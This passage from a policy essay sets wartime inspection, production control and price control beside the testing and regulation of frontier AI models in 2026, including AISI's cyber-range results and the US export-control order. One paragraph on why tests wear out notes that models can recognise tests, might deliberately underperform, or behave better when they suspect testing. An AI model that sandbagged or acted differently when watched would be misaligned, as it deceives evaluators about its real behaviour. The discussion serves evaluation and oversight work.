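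In practice this becomes a rule simple enough to print on a card. The inspector accepts the lot if the first 50 cases contain no defects, the first 90 contain one, or the first 130 contain two, and so on in steps of 40. The inspector rejects it if the second defect turns up by case 21, the third by case 61, or the fourth by case 101.

| | Fixed plan | Sequential plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average sample, lot 1% defective | 100 | 74 |
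| Average sample, lot 5% defective | 100 | 58 |
| Chance of accepting a lot 1% defective | 92% | 95% |
| Chance of accepting a lot 5% defective | 12% | 12% |

Sequential analysis saves the most where each test destroys something expensive. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's later judgement that it was "one of the most powerful and seminal statistical ideas" of its period. Wald's group reported the method in September 1943, within months of Schuyler's complaint, but the government kept it restricted. By the end of the war the army's Quartermaster Corps had set up thousands of sequential plans. Wald published the theory openly in June 1945, in *Sequential tests of statistical hypotheses*.

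### Health physics in the Manhattan Project

Sampling depends on inspectors being able to recognise a defect. The scientists who had to protect workers on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, could not count on recognising a dose of radiation. In 1942 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where physicists were designing the first nuclear reactor, set up a health division under the radiologist Robert Stone. The staff called their work health physics to hide its purpose.

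The first problem was choosing an exposure limit to measure against. Limits had existed for nearly a decade, based on injuries to X-ray workers and to the women who had painted watch dials with radium. The usual American limit was 0.1 roentgen (a unit of X-ray or gamma exposure) a day. But nobody had studied the health of people exposed to anything like a reactor, and Stone's division was small and depended on army money. According to the Nuclear Museum, there was still no agreement on what dose was hazardous, and because construction had begun, there was pressure to accept the existing figures. Stone's staff mostly accepted them.

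Plutonium was harder, because until then it had existed only in microscopic amounts. The project's scientists based their first limit on radium, allowing a worker to carry 5 micrograms of plutonium in the body. In 1945, after animal experiments suggested that plutonium did more damage than they had assumed, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, cut the limit to 1 microgram.

The second problem was that wearable detectors did not exist, according to ORNL, the national laboratory at Oak Ridge. The National Park Service's *Health Physics* reports that some of the available detectors weighed up to 20 pounds. The Chicago group created badges containing photographic film, which radiation darkens, so that a technician could develop the film and estimate the wearer's dose. The badges gave the dose only after exposure, but they were cheap enough to issue to everyone.

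The division then had to set up safety programmes at other sites. Part of the Chicago team moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and three of its members, led by the physicist Herbert Parker, went on to Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State. On 31 December 1943 Stone wrote to his superior that he was worried about the expertise available for Hanford. Parker's monitoring was in place when the first reactor there started in September 1944.

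The monitoring worked reasonably well for the people who wore the badges. Its main failures were in the dose limits and in protecting people outside the site. A worker exposed to the full daily limit for 300 days would have received about 30 roentgens in a year, roughly six times what American rules now allow. The limits also assumed a "tolerance dose" below which radiation did no harm, whereas regulators now assume that any dose adds some risk of cancer.

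The plants that separated plutonium from spent fuel released large amounts of radioactive iodine into the surrounding area, most of it before 1948. Parker's staff measured iodine on the vegetation there, but people took it in mainly through milk from cows that grazed on those plants. Children received most of the dose because their thyroid glands concentrate iodine. The public learned the scale of the releases only in 1986. A federal study of people who had grown up nearby later found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but nobody had measured their exposure during the years it was happening.

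The army therefore had a working inspection system in about two years, then spent decades correcting its standards. Starting inspections with imperfect standards is defensible when the alternative is no monitoring, provided somebody keeps the records needed to find the errors later.

| Case | Need recognised | Routine use | Time | Available at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft inspection | 1912, report on monoplane accidents | July 1915, viewers checking parts | About 3 years | Engineering trades |
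| Acceptance sampling | December 1940, War Department request | 1942, Ordnance tables in force | 1 to 2 years | Bell Laboratories' theory |
| Sequential analysis | Early 1943, Schuyler's complaint | By 1945 | About 2 years | Sampling plans already in use |
| Health physics | 1942, Chicago health division | September 1944, Hanford start-up | About 2 years | X-ray and radium limits |

All of these methods built on earlier work, yet most took about two years to come into general use. The aircraft figure includes a year and a half of peace, when the work was not urgent.

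### Building an AI evaluation

AI evaluators have no inherited theory as good as Dodge's. They have to decide what a dangerous ability would look like, build a test that reveals it, and persuade others that they are interpreting the scores correctly. Cyber evaluations are the clearest example, because success is easy to check. Testers set up a practice network with planted weaknesses, hide a string of text called a flag behind them, and see whether the model can find it.

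The steps below apply to one demanding test of this kind. The times are rough estimates for a small, experienced team, not records of any one project.

| Step | What software can do | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which harm matters and what result would be alarming | Little | 1 to 3 months |
| Build the tasks and the simulated network | Write much of the code and check that tasks are solvable | 2 to 6 months |
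| Time human experts on the same tasks | Little | 2 to 6 weeks |
| Give a new model suitable tools and instructions | Much of it | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Run repeated attempts and score them | Nearly all of it | Days |
| Read the records and interpret the result | Part of it | Days to weeks |

The first three steps take perhaps four to ten months, and the team does them once for each test. The last three take a few weeks, and the team repeats them for every model. Coding agents are shortening the building step, but they help less with deciding what to worry about, which also took the Chicago health division the longest. These estimates apply to tests with clear right answers. Tests in chemistry or biology take longer because experts have to judge each answer and a realistic experiment might be dangerous.

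### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. AISI published its results six days later, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI used two kinds of test. The simpler ones were capture-the-flag challenges, which are single hacking puzzles, at several levels of difficulty. No model had completed an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them. The harder ones were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps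 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's result took closer to three years than six days. AISI had tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window, then with puzzles and finally with ranges, so it already had the range and earlier models' results for comparison. Its testers also had more than six days with Mythos Preview, because AISI had access before the public announcement, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes. A government that founded a testing body today could not expect to match this result within a week of its first model launch.

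Ten attempts is a small sample, and the arithmetic the Ordnance Department used applies here too. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 7 and 65 percent. The average number of steps is more informative, because failed attempts count toward it too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has issued advice on this kind of statistical problem.

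The score also depends on how much the tester spends. AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the results were still improving at that limit. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports the software developer Drew Breunig's conclusion that a defender now has to spend more tokens looking for weaknesses than an attacker will. For a testing body, this means that a score is a minimum, because a criminal with more money could get more out of the same model.

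AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore cautioned that its tests showed Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, the failure gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

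### Why tests wear out

On 13 May, five weeks after Mythos Preview launched, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed both of its ranges (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Out of ten tries at each range, it succeeded six times on The Last Ones and three times on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. A test that the best models pass can no longer rank them or show how fast they are improving. AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack.

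AISI's trend estimates give an idea of how hard the next test has to be. AISI measures models' hacking ability by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend.

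Suppose a new range takes six months to build and should stay useful for another year. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 14-fold over those 18 months (3.8 doublings). To be as hard for models then as The Last Ones was for models in April, the range would need to contain about 280 hours of expert work instead of 20. With eight-month doubling, it would need about 95 hours. Either way, timing human experts becomes much more expensive, and testers will probably have to estimate the total time from parts of the task.

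Some models can also detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's testers have recorded Claude models writing that a scenario looked like a test. This matters less when AISI instructs a model to attack a network and counts the steps it completes, although a model could still deliberately do badly. It matters more when testers want to know what a model will do unprompted, such as whether it will deceive its user. Picking a cartridge case for the sample does not change whether it is defective, and Dodge's calculations depend on that. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests.

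Even without this problem, rare behaviour is hard to detect. When testers run 3,000 trials and see no bad result, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model with millions of users could still misbehave thousands of times a day. Testers can easily run more trials, but they choose the situations to test, and users will produce others that nobody thought of. Hanford's monitors similarly did not anticipate that people would be exposed to radiation through milk.

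Finally, testing is limited because testers mostly see the finished product. AID's inspectors examined the raw material and the manufacturing process as well as the aircraft. AISI's researchers do not receive details of how the leading models are trained, so they cannot check whether a developer's training data included problems like the ones in the test, or whether training to improve a score merely taught the model to recognise the test. Whether a government can compel developers to supply this information is more a legal question than a technical one.

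### The American standards institute's platform

Keeping test questions from everyone who builds models partly solves the problem of contaminated tests, because developers can't train on the questions. On 27 July 2026 NIST announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that does this. According to NIST (2026), some participants supply a private dataset and a task to perform on it, and others submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in a closed environment and scores them all in the same way. Data owners learn which models do their task best, and developers learn how their models compare with rivals'.

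AITE tests usefulness more than danger. In its first three tasks, models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. But the same arrangement would work for either kind of test, and it spreads the slow work of writing questions among people who already know the subject and have the data. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark also relied on secret questions, but a single contractor wrote and held them.

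The platform is at a very early stage. It launched with three tests and results from one model. Its road map, dated 24 July, sets out four phases, from a "very limited number" of additional tests to continuous growth, and aims for hundreds of tests and full automation. NIST (2026) gives no dates for the phases because the pace depends on its own capacity and on how many people take part. The platform will test models in order of arrival, which would be a poor rule in an emergency.

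NIST is also writing instructions for people who want to build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST published a draft in August, open for public comment until 6 October, with a four-stage method for designing evaluations to suit an organisation's own aims. The draft is the nearest thing so far to the Ordnance Department's manuals. But while an army inspector in 1942 looked up two numbers in a table, someone following NIST's method has to decide what to test and what counts as a failure, which an eight-day course is unlikely to teach.

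## Getting information and compliance from firms

An inspector with a good test still needs the firm to hand over its product and information about how it made the product. The firm may refuse, or it may never have collected the information. The US government faced both problems after 1940, when it tried to convert the country's industry to war production. It began by advising firms, then issued legally binding orders, and took about three years in all to gain working control.

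### From advice to command, 1940–1942

In late May 1940, with German armies deep in France, Roosevelt appointed seven advisers to a commission on defence. Each built up a small staff to study what a war would require in one field, such as raw materials, factory output or prices, but none could give orders to firms.

In January 1941 Roosevelt moved the commission's industrial work to a new Office of Production Management (OPM) under the car executive William Knudsen and the union leader Sidney Hillman. When reporters asked why he did not want one responsible head, he replied, "I have a single, responsible head; his name is Knudsen and Hillman." The partnership worked better than its critics expected, but it had little authority. According to *Laying Administrative Foundations*, OPM could only "survey, analyze, and summarize" the quantities that the army and navy said they needed, and the services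 kept the legal power to place contracts.

OPM's one strong tool was the priority rating, which required suppliers to fill rated defence orders before ordinary ones. Its first priority order, for aluminium, took effect on 22 March 1941, almost ten months after Roosevelt appointed the advisers. Producers also benefited, because civilian customers could not hold them liable for delays the order caused.

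Roosevelt handled oil in a similar way. In May 1941 he made Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, petroleum coordinator, and asked about 20 agencies to tell Ickes in advance of any plan that might affect supplies. If Ickes thought needless drilling was using up steel, he could only recommend that OPM stop it. His office still surveyed the industry's production, refining and transport before Pearl Harbor, using staff and committees drawn from the oil companies. Ickes got firmer powers only in December 1942, after agencies had negotiated for four months. An overseer without authority can evidently learn a lot about an industry, at least when the industry wants much the same outcome.

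In January 1942 Roosevelt abolished the Office of Production Management and gave his powers over industry and raw materials to the War Production Board, whose chairman, Donald Nelson, made the decisions with advice from its members. *Defensive War*, another part of the same official history, counts about 400 wartime orders that banned scarce materials from particular uses, such as chrome on baby carriages, and about 350 that limited or banned whole products. Most date from 1942. Officials need to know very little to ban chrome from baby carriages, but far more to decide which of several urgent programmes should get the metal.

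### Why priority ratings failed

The armed services placed over $100 billion in contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the economy had ever produced in a year. Nelson left purchasing to them because he feared a new buying organisation would slow production. In March he also let them assign all military priority ratings, so the officers ordering steel decided how urgent their own orders were.

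In a hypothetical quarter, the mills can supply 100,000 tons of steel. The navy orders 60,000 tons for escort ships, the army 50,000 for tanks and the rubber programme 30,000 for new factories. All three orders carry the top rating, and mills fill equally rated orders by date of arrival. The navy's order came first and the rubber programme's last.

| Thousand tons of steel | Top-rated orders | Delivered | Delivered after rubber gets a higher rating | Fixed allotment |
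|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escort ships | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Tanks | 50 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| Rubber factories | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rubber factories at first get nothing. If officials give rubber a new, higher rating, the tank programme drops to 10,000 tons. The army will then demand the higher rating too, and once all three programmes have it, the queue is back where it started. This is roughly what happened. The ratings began as A, B and C, then A-1-a was added, then AA and AAA. A rating fixed an order's place in the queue but not a quantity, so new ratings could never reduce 140,000 tons of orders to 100,000.

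Ratings also left firms with mismatched supplies. If a tank takes 20 tons of steel, the army's first delivery of 40,000 tons is enough for 2,000 tanks. But if its copper orders bring in only enough for 1,200 tanks, 16,000 tons of steel will sit unused while the rubber factories have none.

The real system was looser than the example. A contractor could attach his rating to any material he judged he needed, and the rating never expired. The WPB's Requirements Committee divided each quarter's supply between programmes, but the people issuing ratings exceeded its figures, and a rating became what *Defensive War* calls a "hunting license". In June 1942 manufacturers sent Washington as many as 130,000 applications a week for help getting supplies. Over the summer, scores of production lines closed because the programmes were competing for the same parts.

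### What the War Production Board did not know

The ratings hid a simpler cause of the shortages, which was that nobody had checked whether industry could carry out all the programmes at once. In January 1942 WPB staff added up the services' plans for the year and got about $60 billion, against an estimated capacity of about $40 billion. Industry beat the estimate by 10 percent, according to *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the history, but that still left a large gap. The army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, which was roughly what the army got.

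In October Robert Nathan, the economist who led the WPB's Planning Committee, reported that the plans for 1943 came to $115 billion and were beyond the country's capacity. Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the military chiefs to revise them.

The arithmetic was easy, but getting honest figures was hard because supply officers overstated how much they needed and how soon. War Production Board reviewers caught some officers trying to have goods finished in 1942 that the services would not ship for another two years. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort ships against submarines.

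The WPB also did not know what each factory needed or already had. It tried to find out through the Production Requirements Plan, under which every manufacturer reported its products, stocks and orders, and the metals it would need in the next quarter. The WPB added up the requests, cut them to fit the supply and authorised each factory to buy a set amount. It could cut a factory's steel and copper together, which addressed the mismatch between metals. A few firms used the plan voluntarily from December 1941, and Nelson made it compulsory in June 1942. *Defensive War* says the plan covered some 30,000 plants from the third quarter of that year, while *Full Tide of War* says it covered 10,000 larger contractors from October.

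Critics inside the WPB and the services thought the plan unworkable. A firm that made valves seldom knew whether they would end up in a warship or a refinery, so its return could not show which programme it served. Because the authorisations followed orders already on each firm's books, it would be hard to change course when military needs changed. A firm might have to close because an official had lost its paperwork, even if it made parts for bombsights. The army had its own reason to object, since the plan would have replaced the rating system that its officers helped to run. The returns did reveal large surplus stocks, and the plan's defenders expected industry to learn the forms within a few quarters, but it did not get that long. By November, Time magazine was reporting that the plan had strangled itself in red tape.

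### The Controlled Materials Plan

In September 1942 Nelson made Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who chaired the Army-Navy Munitions Board, a vice chairman of the WPB. Eberstadt inherited several competing schemes. A committee back from England wanted the British system of steel allocation, a group of car engineers wanted to issue warrants for materials with each contract, and the services wanted a fixed percentage of every metal to distribute as they liked. He put their supporters in a room with British advisers and came out with a compromise, which Nelson announced on 2 November as the Controlled Materials Plan. *Victory* (1942), the Office of War Information's weekly bulletin, called the system "vertical" because the metal followed the chain of contracts downwards.

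Each quarter the large government purchasers, known as claimant agencies, stated how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes would need. The U.S. Naval Institute (1943) lists fourteen of them, from the War Department to the National Housing Agency. The Requirements Committee compared their total requests with the expected supply and allotted each agency a fixed tonnage. Each agency divided its tonnage among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs to their subcontractors, who could do the same in turn.

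In the hypothetical quarter, the committee would allot 45,000 tons to ships, 35,000 to tanks and 20,000 to rubber. A tank builder that received 10,000 tons from the army might keep 6,000 for hulls and pass 4,000 to the firm making turrets. Every allotment would come out of the same 100,000 tons, so valid orders could not exceed what the mills could supply. The army would have steel for 1,750 tanks, and the committee could allot it enough copper for the same number. That is fewer tanks than the army wanted, but the army would know the number in advance.

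The WPB needed to control only three metals, not everything a factory used, because almost every weapon and machine contained at least one of them and because it could count what the mills and smelters produced. It had to make separate arrangements for repairs, mines and most civilian goods, where the chain of contracts was too long or did not exist.

In January 1943 the U.S. Naval Institute reported that nobody had yet found a way to get the facts about material requirements. It compared several methods of estimating them, including the agencies' own figures, the producers' order books and returns from every company that used the metal. The Controlled Materials Plan relied on the agencies, which knew what they were buying and could ask their contractors what went into it. The WPB could then concentrate on a dozen or so totals instead of forms from thousands of factories. This gave the services,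 which had been padding their requests, more power over contractors, but the WPB could risk it because it still set the totals.

The plan took eight months to prepare, during which the WPB ran schools for officers, businessmen and its own staff. It came partly into force on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July. Nelson had dismissed Eberstadt in February after a quarrel over who controlled the board's industry divisions.

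Parts such as valves and motors still moved under the old ratings. The navy might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the army waited for equipment it needed urgently. In February 1943 the WPB began to require delivery schedules from the makers of the scarcest parts. In June it asked contractors to tell their suppliers which final product each part was for, and in September it made this compulsory. It dropped much of the system the following February because the paperwork had become unworkable.

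| System | Start | What officials did not know | How they tried to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers | May 1940 | What a war would require | Studies by small staffs |
| Priority ratings | March 1941 | Whether industry could fill all the rated orders | Adding up the services' programmes, from January 1942 |
| Production Requirements Plan | June 1942 | What each factory needed and held | Returns from every factory |
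| Controlled Materials Plan | April to July 1943 | How much metal each military programme needed | Claimant agencies and their contractors |
| Scheduling of parts | February 1943 | Which final product each part was for | Reports passed down the chain of contracts |

Compliance was easier to get than information, because a factory without an allotment could not get metal and most industrialists wanted to help win the war. The WPB took a few test cases to court, but it relied mainly on persuasion and on an Appeals Board that heard complaints from firms and that Nelson, as a matter of policy, never overruled. The WPB also consulted more than 750 industry committees, whose members paid their own expenses and received no confidential information. Some of the government's contact with firms predated the war. *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back on its Feet* (Hacker 2025) reports that over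 90 percent of wartime ordnance contracts went to companies that the army had surveyed between the wars, and that the gunmaker Winchester judged that this early contact had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle.

The Controlled Materials Plan came into full operation on 1 July 1943, 37 months after the advisers were appointed. For the last 17 of those months, the WPB already had the legal power to tell factories what to make. Munitions output had risen steeply during 1942, before the plan started, so the plan does not explain most of that growth. The plan did make the programmes fit together, so 1 July 1943 is a reasonable date for when the government had working control, but a poor one for when American war production succeeded.

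### Voluntary testing agreements

AI testers need access to a model before its developer releases it. Since August 2024 the Commerce Department's testing centre has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test their major models before and after release. Many of the other leading developers joined them in early May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests.

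Developers have reasons to take part voluntarily. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argues that no company wants to read that it bypassed federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks. The paper proposes a test period of two or three weeks before release. If the centre found a serious threat, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, could draw on an existing fund to help those at risk.

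Ball and Frazier preferred a voluntary scheme partly because they doubted that the president could lawfully impose a compulsory one. The most likely legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. It allows the president to make firms accept defence contracts and give those contracts priority, much as OPM's ratings did, and it allows officials to inspect companies' books. Ball and Frazier thought that neither power covered an order to hand over a model for testing. President Biden had relied on the act in 2023 to require AI model testing, but Trump revoked his order in 2025. Ball and Frazier dismissed two other laws, an emergency economic powers act and a communications act, as even weaker grounds.

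### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order tells several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. This section of the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

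The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the tests and the framework, and received no new money for the work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The order does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if they and the developer disagree about a flaw.

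### The export-control order of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as a model for general use, with safeguards against hacking. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent a letter telling the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

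Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and the model found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But Anthropic also said that the US government and AISI had both helped test the safeguards before launch, so the government had relevant evidence to consult.

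The Brennan Center reports that the department apparently acted on a tip from another company. The order came seven weeks before the classified tests were due.

Commerce backed down in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend networks and infrastructure, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after the models had been unavailable to the public for 19 days. In return, Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the two sides as having settled into a fragile truce.

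### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it limited them to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes these partners as vetted by the government. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

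Critics on both the left and the right say these events amount to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, which made OpenAI's consent voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion, citing the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6.

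There is also a case that the word "voluntary" is accurate. The order explicitly rules out licensing, and developers had been sharing models with the government for almost two years before anyone threatened them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees the order as broadly continuing an approach based on voluntary tests and partnerships. OpenAI presented the limited release as part of its continuing work with the government.

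The critics have the stronger argument about June. A company that has just watched a rival lose its best products through a letter is not, in any ordinary sense, free to refuse a request. Still, two cases in one month are thin evidence of a permanent system, and the arrangement lacks features that make licensing tolerable to firms, such as published standards and a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. Developers may have seen the terms, but outsiders cannot check whether officials apply them equally.

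The legal position is also unsettled. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block any permit scheme without a basis in statute. Commerce avoided that test by using export controls. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that Commerce's letter cited "emerging and foundational technologies", a phrase from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's own staff. Letting a customer use a model over the internet may not count as exporting it, since Commerce advised in 2009 that selling remote computing power was not in itself an export. But Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from much of the court review that other agency decisions face, so a company would find it hard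 to challenge this quickly in court.

Critics suspected that the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts influenced the decision, but the administration's allies denied this. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. In its statement, Anthropic similarly asked for a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute.

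### The powers of the EU AI Office

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office can require developers of general-purpose models to supply documents and information (article 91), including an account of how they trained their models. AISI's researchers do not receive such an account. The office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (article 92). The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

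The act became law in August 2024. Developers' duties began a year later, and under the act's original timetable the office's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, but the delays it proposed mainly concerned rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, not these powers. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the office has formally used its powers since August 2026, so the start of working control in Europe cannot be reliably dated.

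Legal power may also make informal access harder to get. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but the code doesn't define the term, so how much access it requires is open to dispute.

### Command without information

The American government removed two leading models from the market with one letter. As with the WPB's bans on chrome trim, officials could stop an activity without understanding it well. Making exceptions took longer, and Commerce needed two weeks to clear a small group of defenders to use Mythos 5 again. Its order was aimed at foreign adversaries but also cut off American hospitals and banks.

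An AI overseer has some advantages over the War Production Board (WPB). It deals with a handful of frontier developers instead of thousands of factories, and it can run a model itself instead of relying on the developer's figures. But it can't offer firms anything comparable to the metal that the WPB allocated. A developer that cooperates gets early warning of flaws and perhaps, as the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) suggests, some commercial benefit from being a trusted partner, but a bad test result may delay its most valuable product.

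Expert staff alone would not have prevented the mistakes of 1942. The WPB's Requirements Committee knew roughly how much steel there was, but military officers elsewhere issued priority ratings without regard to its figures. The Controlled Materials Plan worked because nobody could issue an allotment outside the committee's totals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had a centre that had been testing frontier models for almost two years, and a separate bureau that controlled exports. The bureau issued the order, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence.

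## Supervising a whole economy: the Office of Price Administration

The War Production Board could steer industry by counting three metals, but the Office of Price Administration (OPA) had to oversee prices across the economy. In March 1944, its administrator, Chester Bowles, told a Senate committee that his staff regulated more than 8 million prices in 3 million businesses, and the rents of 14 million homes (*Statement of Chester Bowles, Administrator, Office of Price Administration*). Less than four years earlier, the OPA had been a small division that could only give advice.

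### From advice to law

Basic commodity prices in the United States rose 25 percent in the first month of the European war, according to *OPA Is Our Battle Line* (1943), an employee handbook from the Office of Price Administration (OPA). Roosevelt did not act until 29 May 1940, when he made the economist Leon Henderson one of his seven defence advisers, responsible for prices. Henderson's accounting staff began on 20 June with a single consultant, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Price Administration*. In February 1941 his division issued its first price ceiling, for second-hand machine tools. Roosevelt widened the division's remit that April, then narrowed it in August and renamed the agency the OPA.

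Until 1942 Henderson could publish a maximum price but had no clear power to punish a firm that ignored it. Staff called this "jawbone control". By February 1942 they had issued 105 price schedules and reached about 120 voluntary agreements with industry groups. *Fighting Inflation*, another chapter of the official history of the war administration, points out that voluntary restraint penalised the businesses that cooperated, since their competitors could charge more. The cost of living rose almost 1 percent a month during 1941.

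Roosevelt asked Congress for a price control law on 30 July 1941 and signed it six months later, on 30 January 1942. Lend-lease had taken a third as long. Farm organisations fought for high ceilings on food prices and won a rule that the OPA could not cap a farm product until its price reached at least 110 percent of "parity", the price that would give farmers the same buying power as before the First World War. Henderson left wages out of the bill because unions opposed wage control and he thought the job was already hard enough.

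The Emergency Price Control Act gave the OPA strong enforcement powers. Courts could jail a violator for a year, impose a $5,000 fine, order a firm to comply or suspend its right to sell a product. An overcharged customer could sue for $50 or three times the overcharge, whichever was more. A firm could challenge a price ceiling before a special Emergency Court of Appeals, but the ceiling stayed in force while the judges considered the case.

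### The general freeze of April 1942

Henderson's staff had planned to cap prices one product at a time, wherever they rose too fast. They gave up that plan on 28 April 1942, 88 days after the act became law, when the OPA issued the General Maximum Price Regulation. The regulation barred each seller from charging more than its own highest March price for nearly everything an ordinary consumer bought.

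Central officials need very little expertise to freeze prices. Suppose a town has ten grocers who each sell 1,000 items. To set the right price for each item in each shop, officials would have to make 10,000 decisions and know each grocer's costs. With a freeze, they make one decision, and each grocer looks up the March prices in his own records.

The price ceilings immediately slowed inflation in the goods they covered. The Office of Price Administration's *Third Quarterly Report for the Period Ended October 31, 1942* (1943) states that prices of the controlled items rose 18 percent in the year before May 1942 and only half a percent in the next five months. But the parity rule exempted foods that made up 40 percent of the average food budget, and their prices rose 15.9 percent in those five months. Congress loosened the rule on 2 October, and three days later the OPA extended its ceilings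 to 90 percent of food.

The freeze also squeezed shopkeepers between the wholesale and retail ceilings. Wholesale prices had risen before March, but many shops were still selling older stock at lower prices, which became their ceilings. One retailer could charge no more than $1.75 for a case of asparagus that now cost $2 to replace. By June, with a record harvest in the fields, canners and distributors were threatening to stop work. The OPA wanted the government to cover the difference with subsidies, but Congress had shown that it wanted flexible farm prices, so the agency raised ceilings on canned fruit and vegetables instead.

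Hundreds of other firms petitioned for relief. The national office had neither the data to judge their claims nor a general policy for deciding them. The petitions overwhelmed its staff for the summer and delayed for months the tailored rules that would have made many of the petitions unnecessary. The OPA's lawyers, who had their own chain of command, could also spend months disputing the wording of a regulation with the people who had to administer it.

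A separate ceiling for each shop was also hard to check, because customers could not tell what the shop had charged in March. According to the Oregon Secretary of State's *Holding the Line on Inflation*, some manufacturers changed a product slightly and sold it as a new one, while others lowered quality, ended discounts or dropped their cheaper lines.

| Fault | When it appeared | Correction | Time taken |
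|---|---|---|---|
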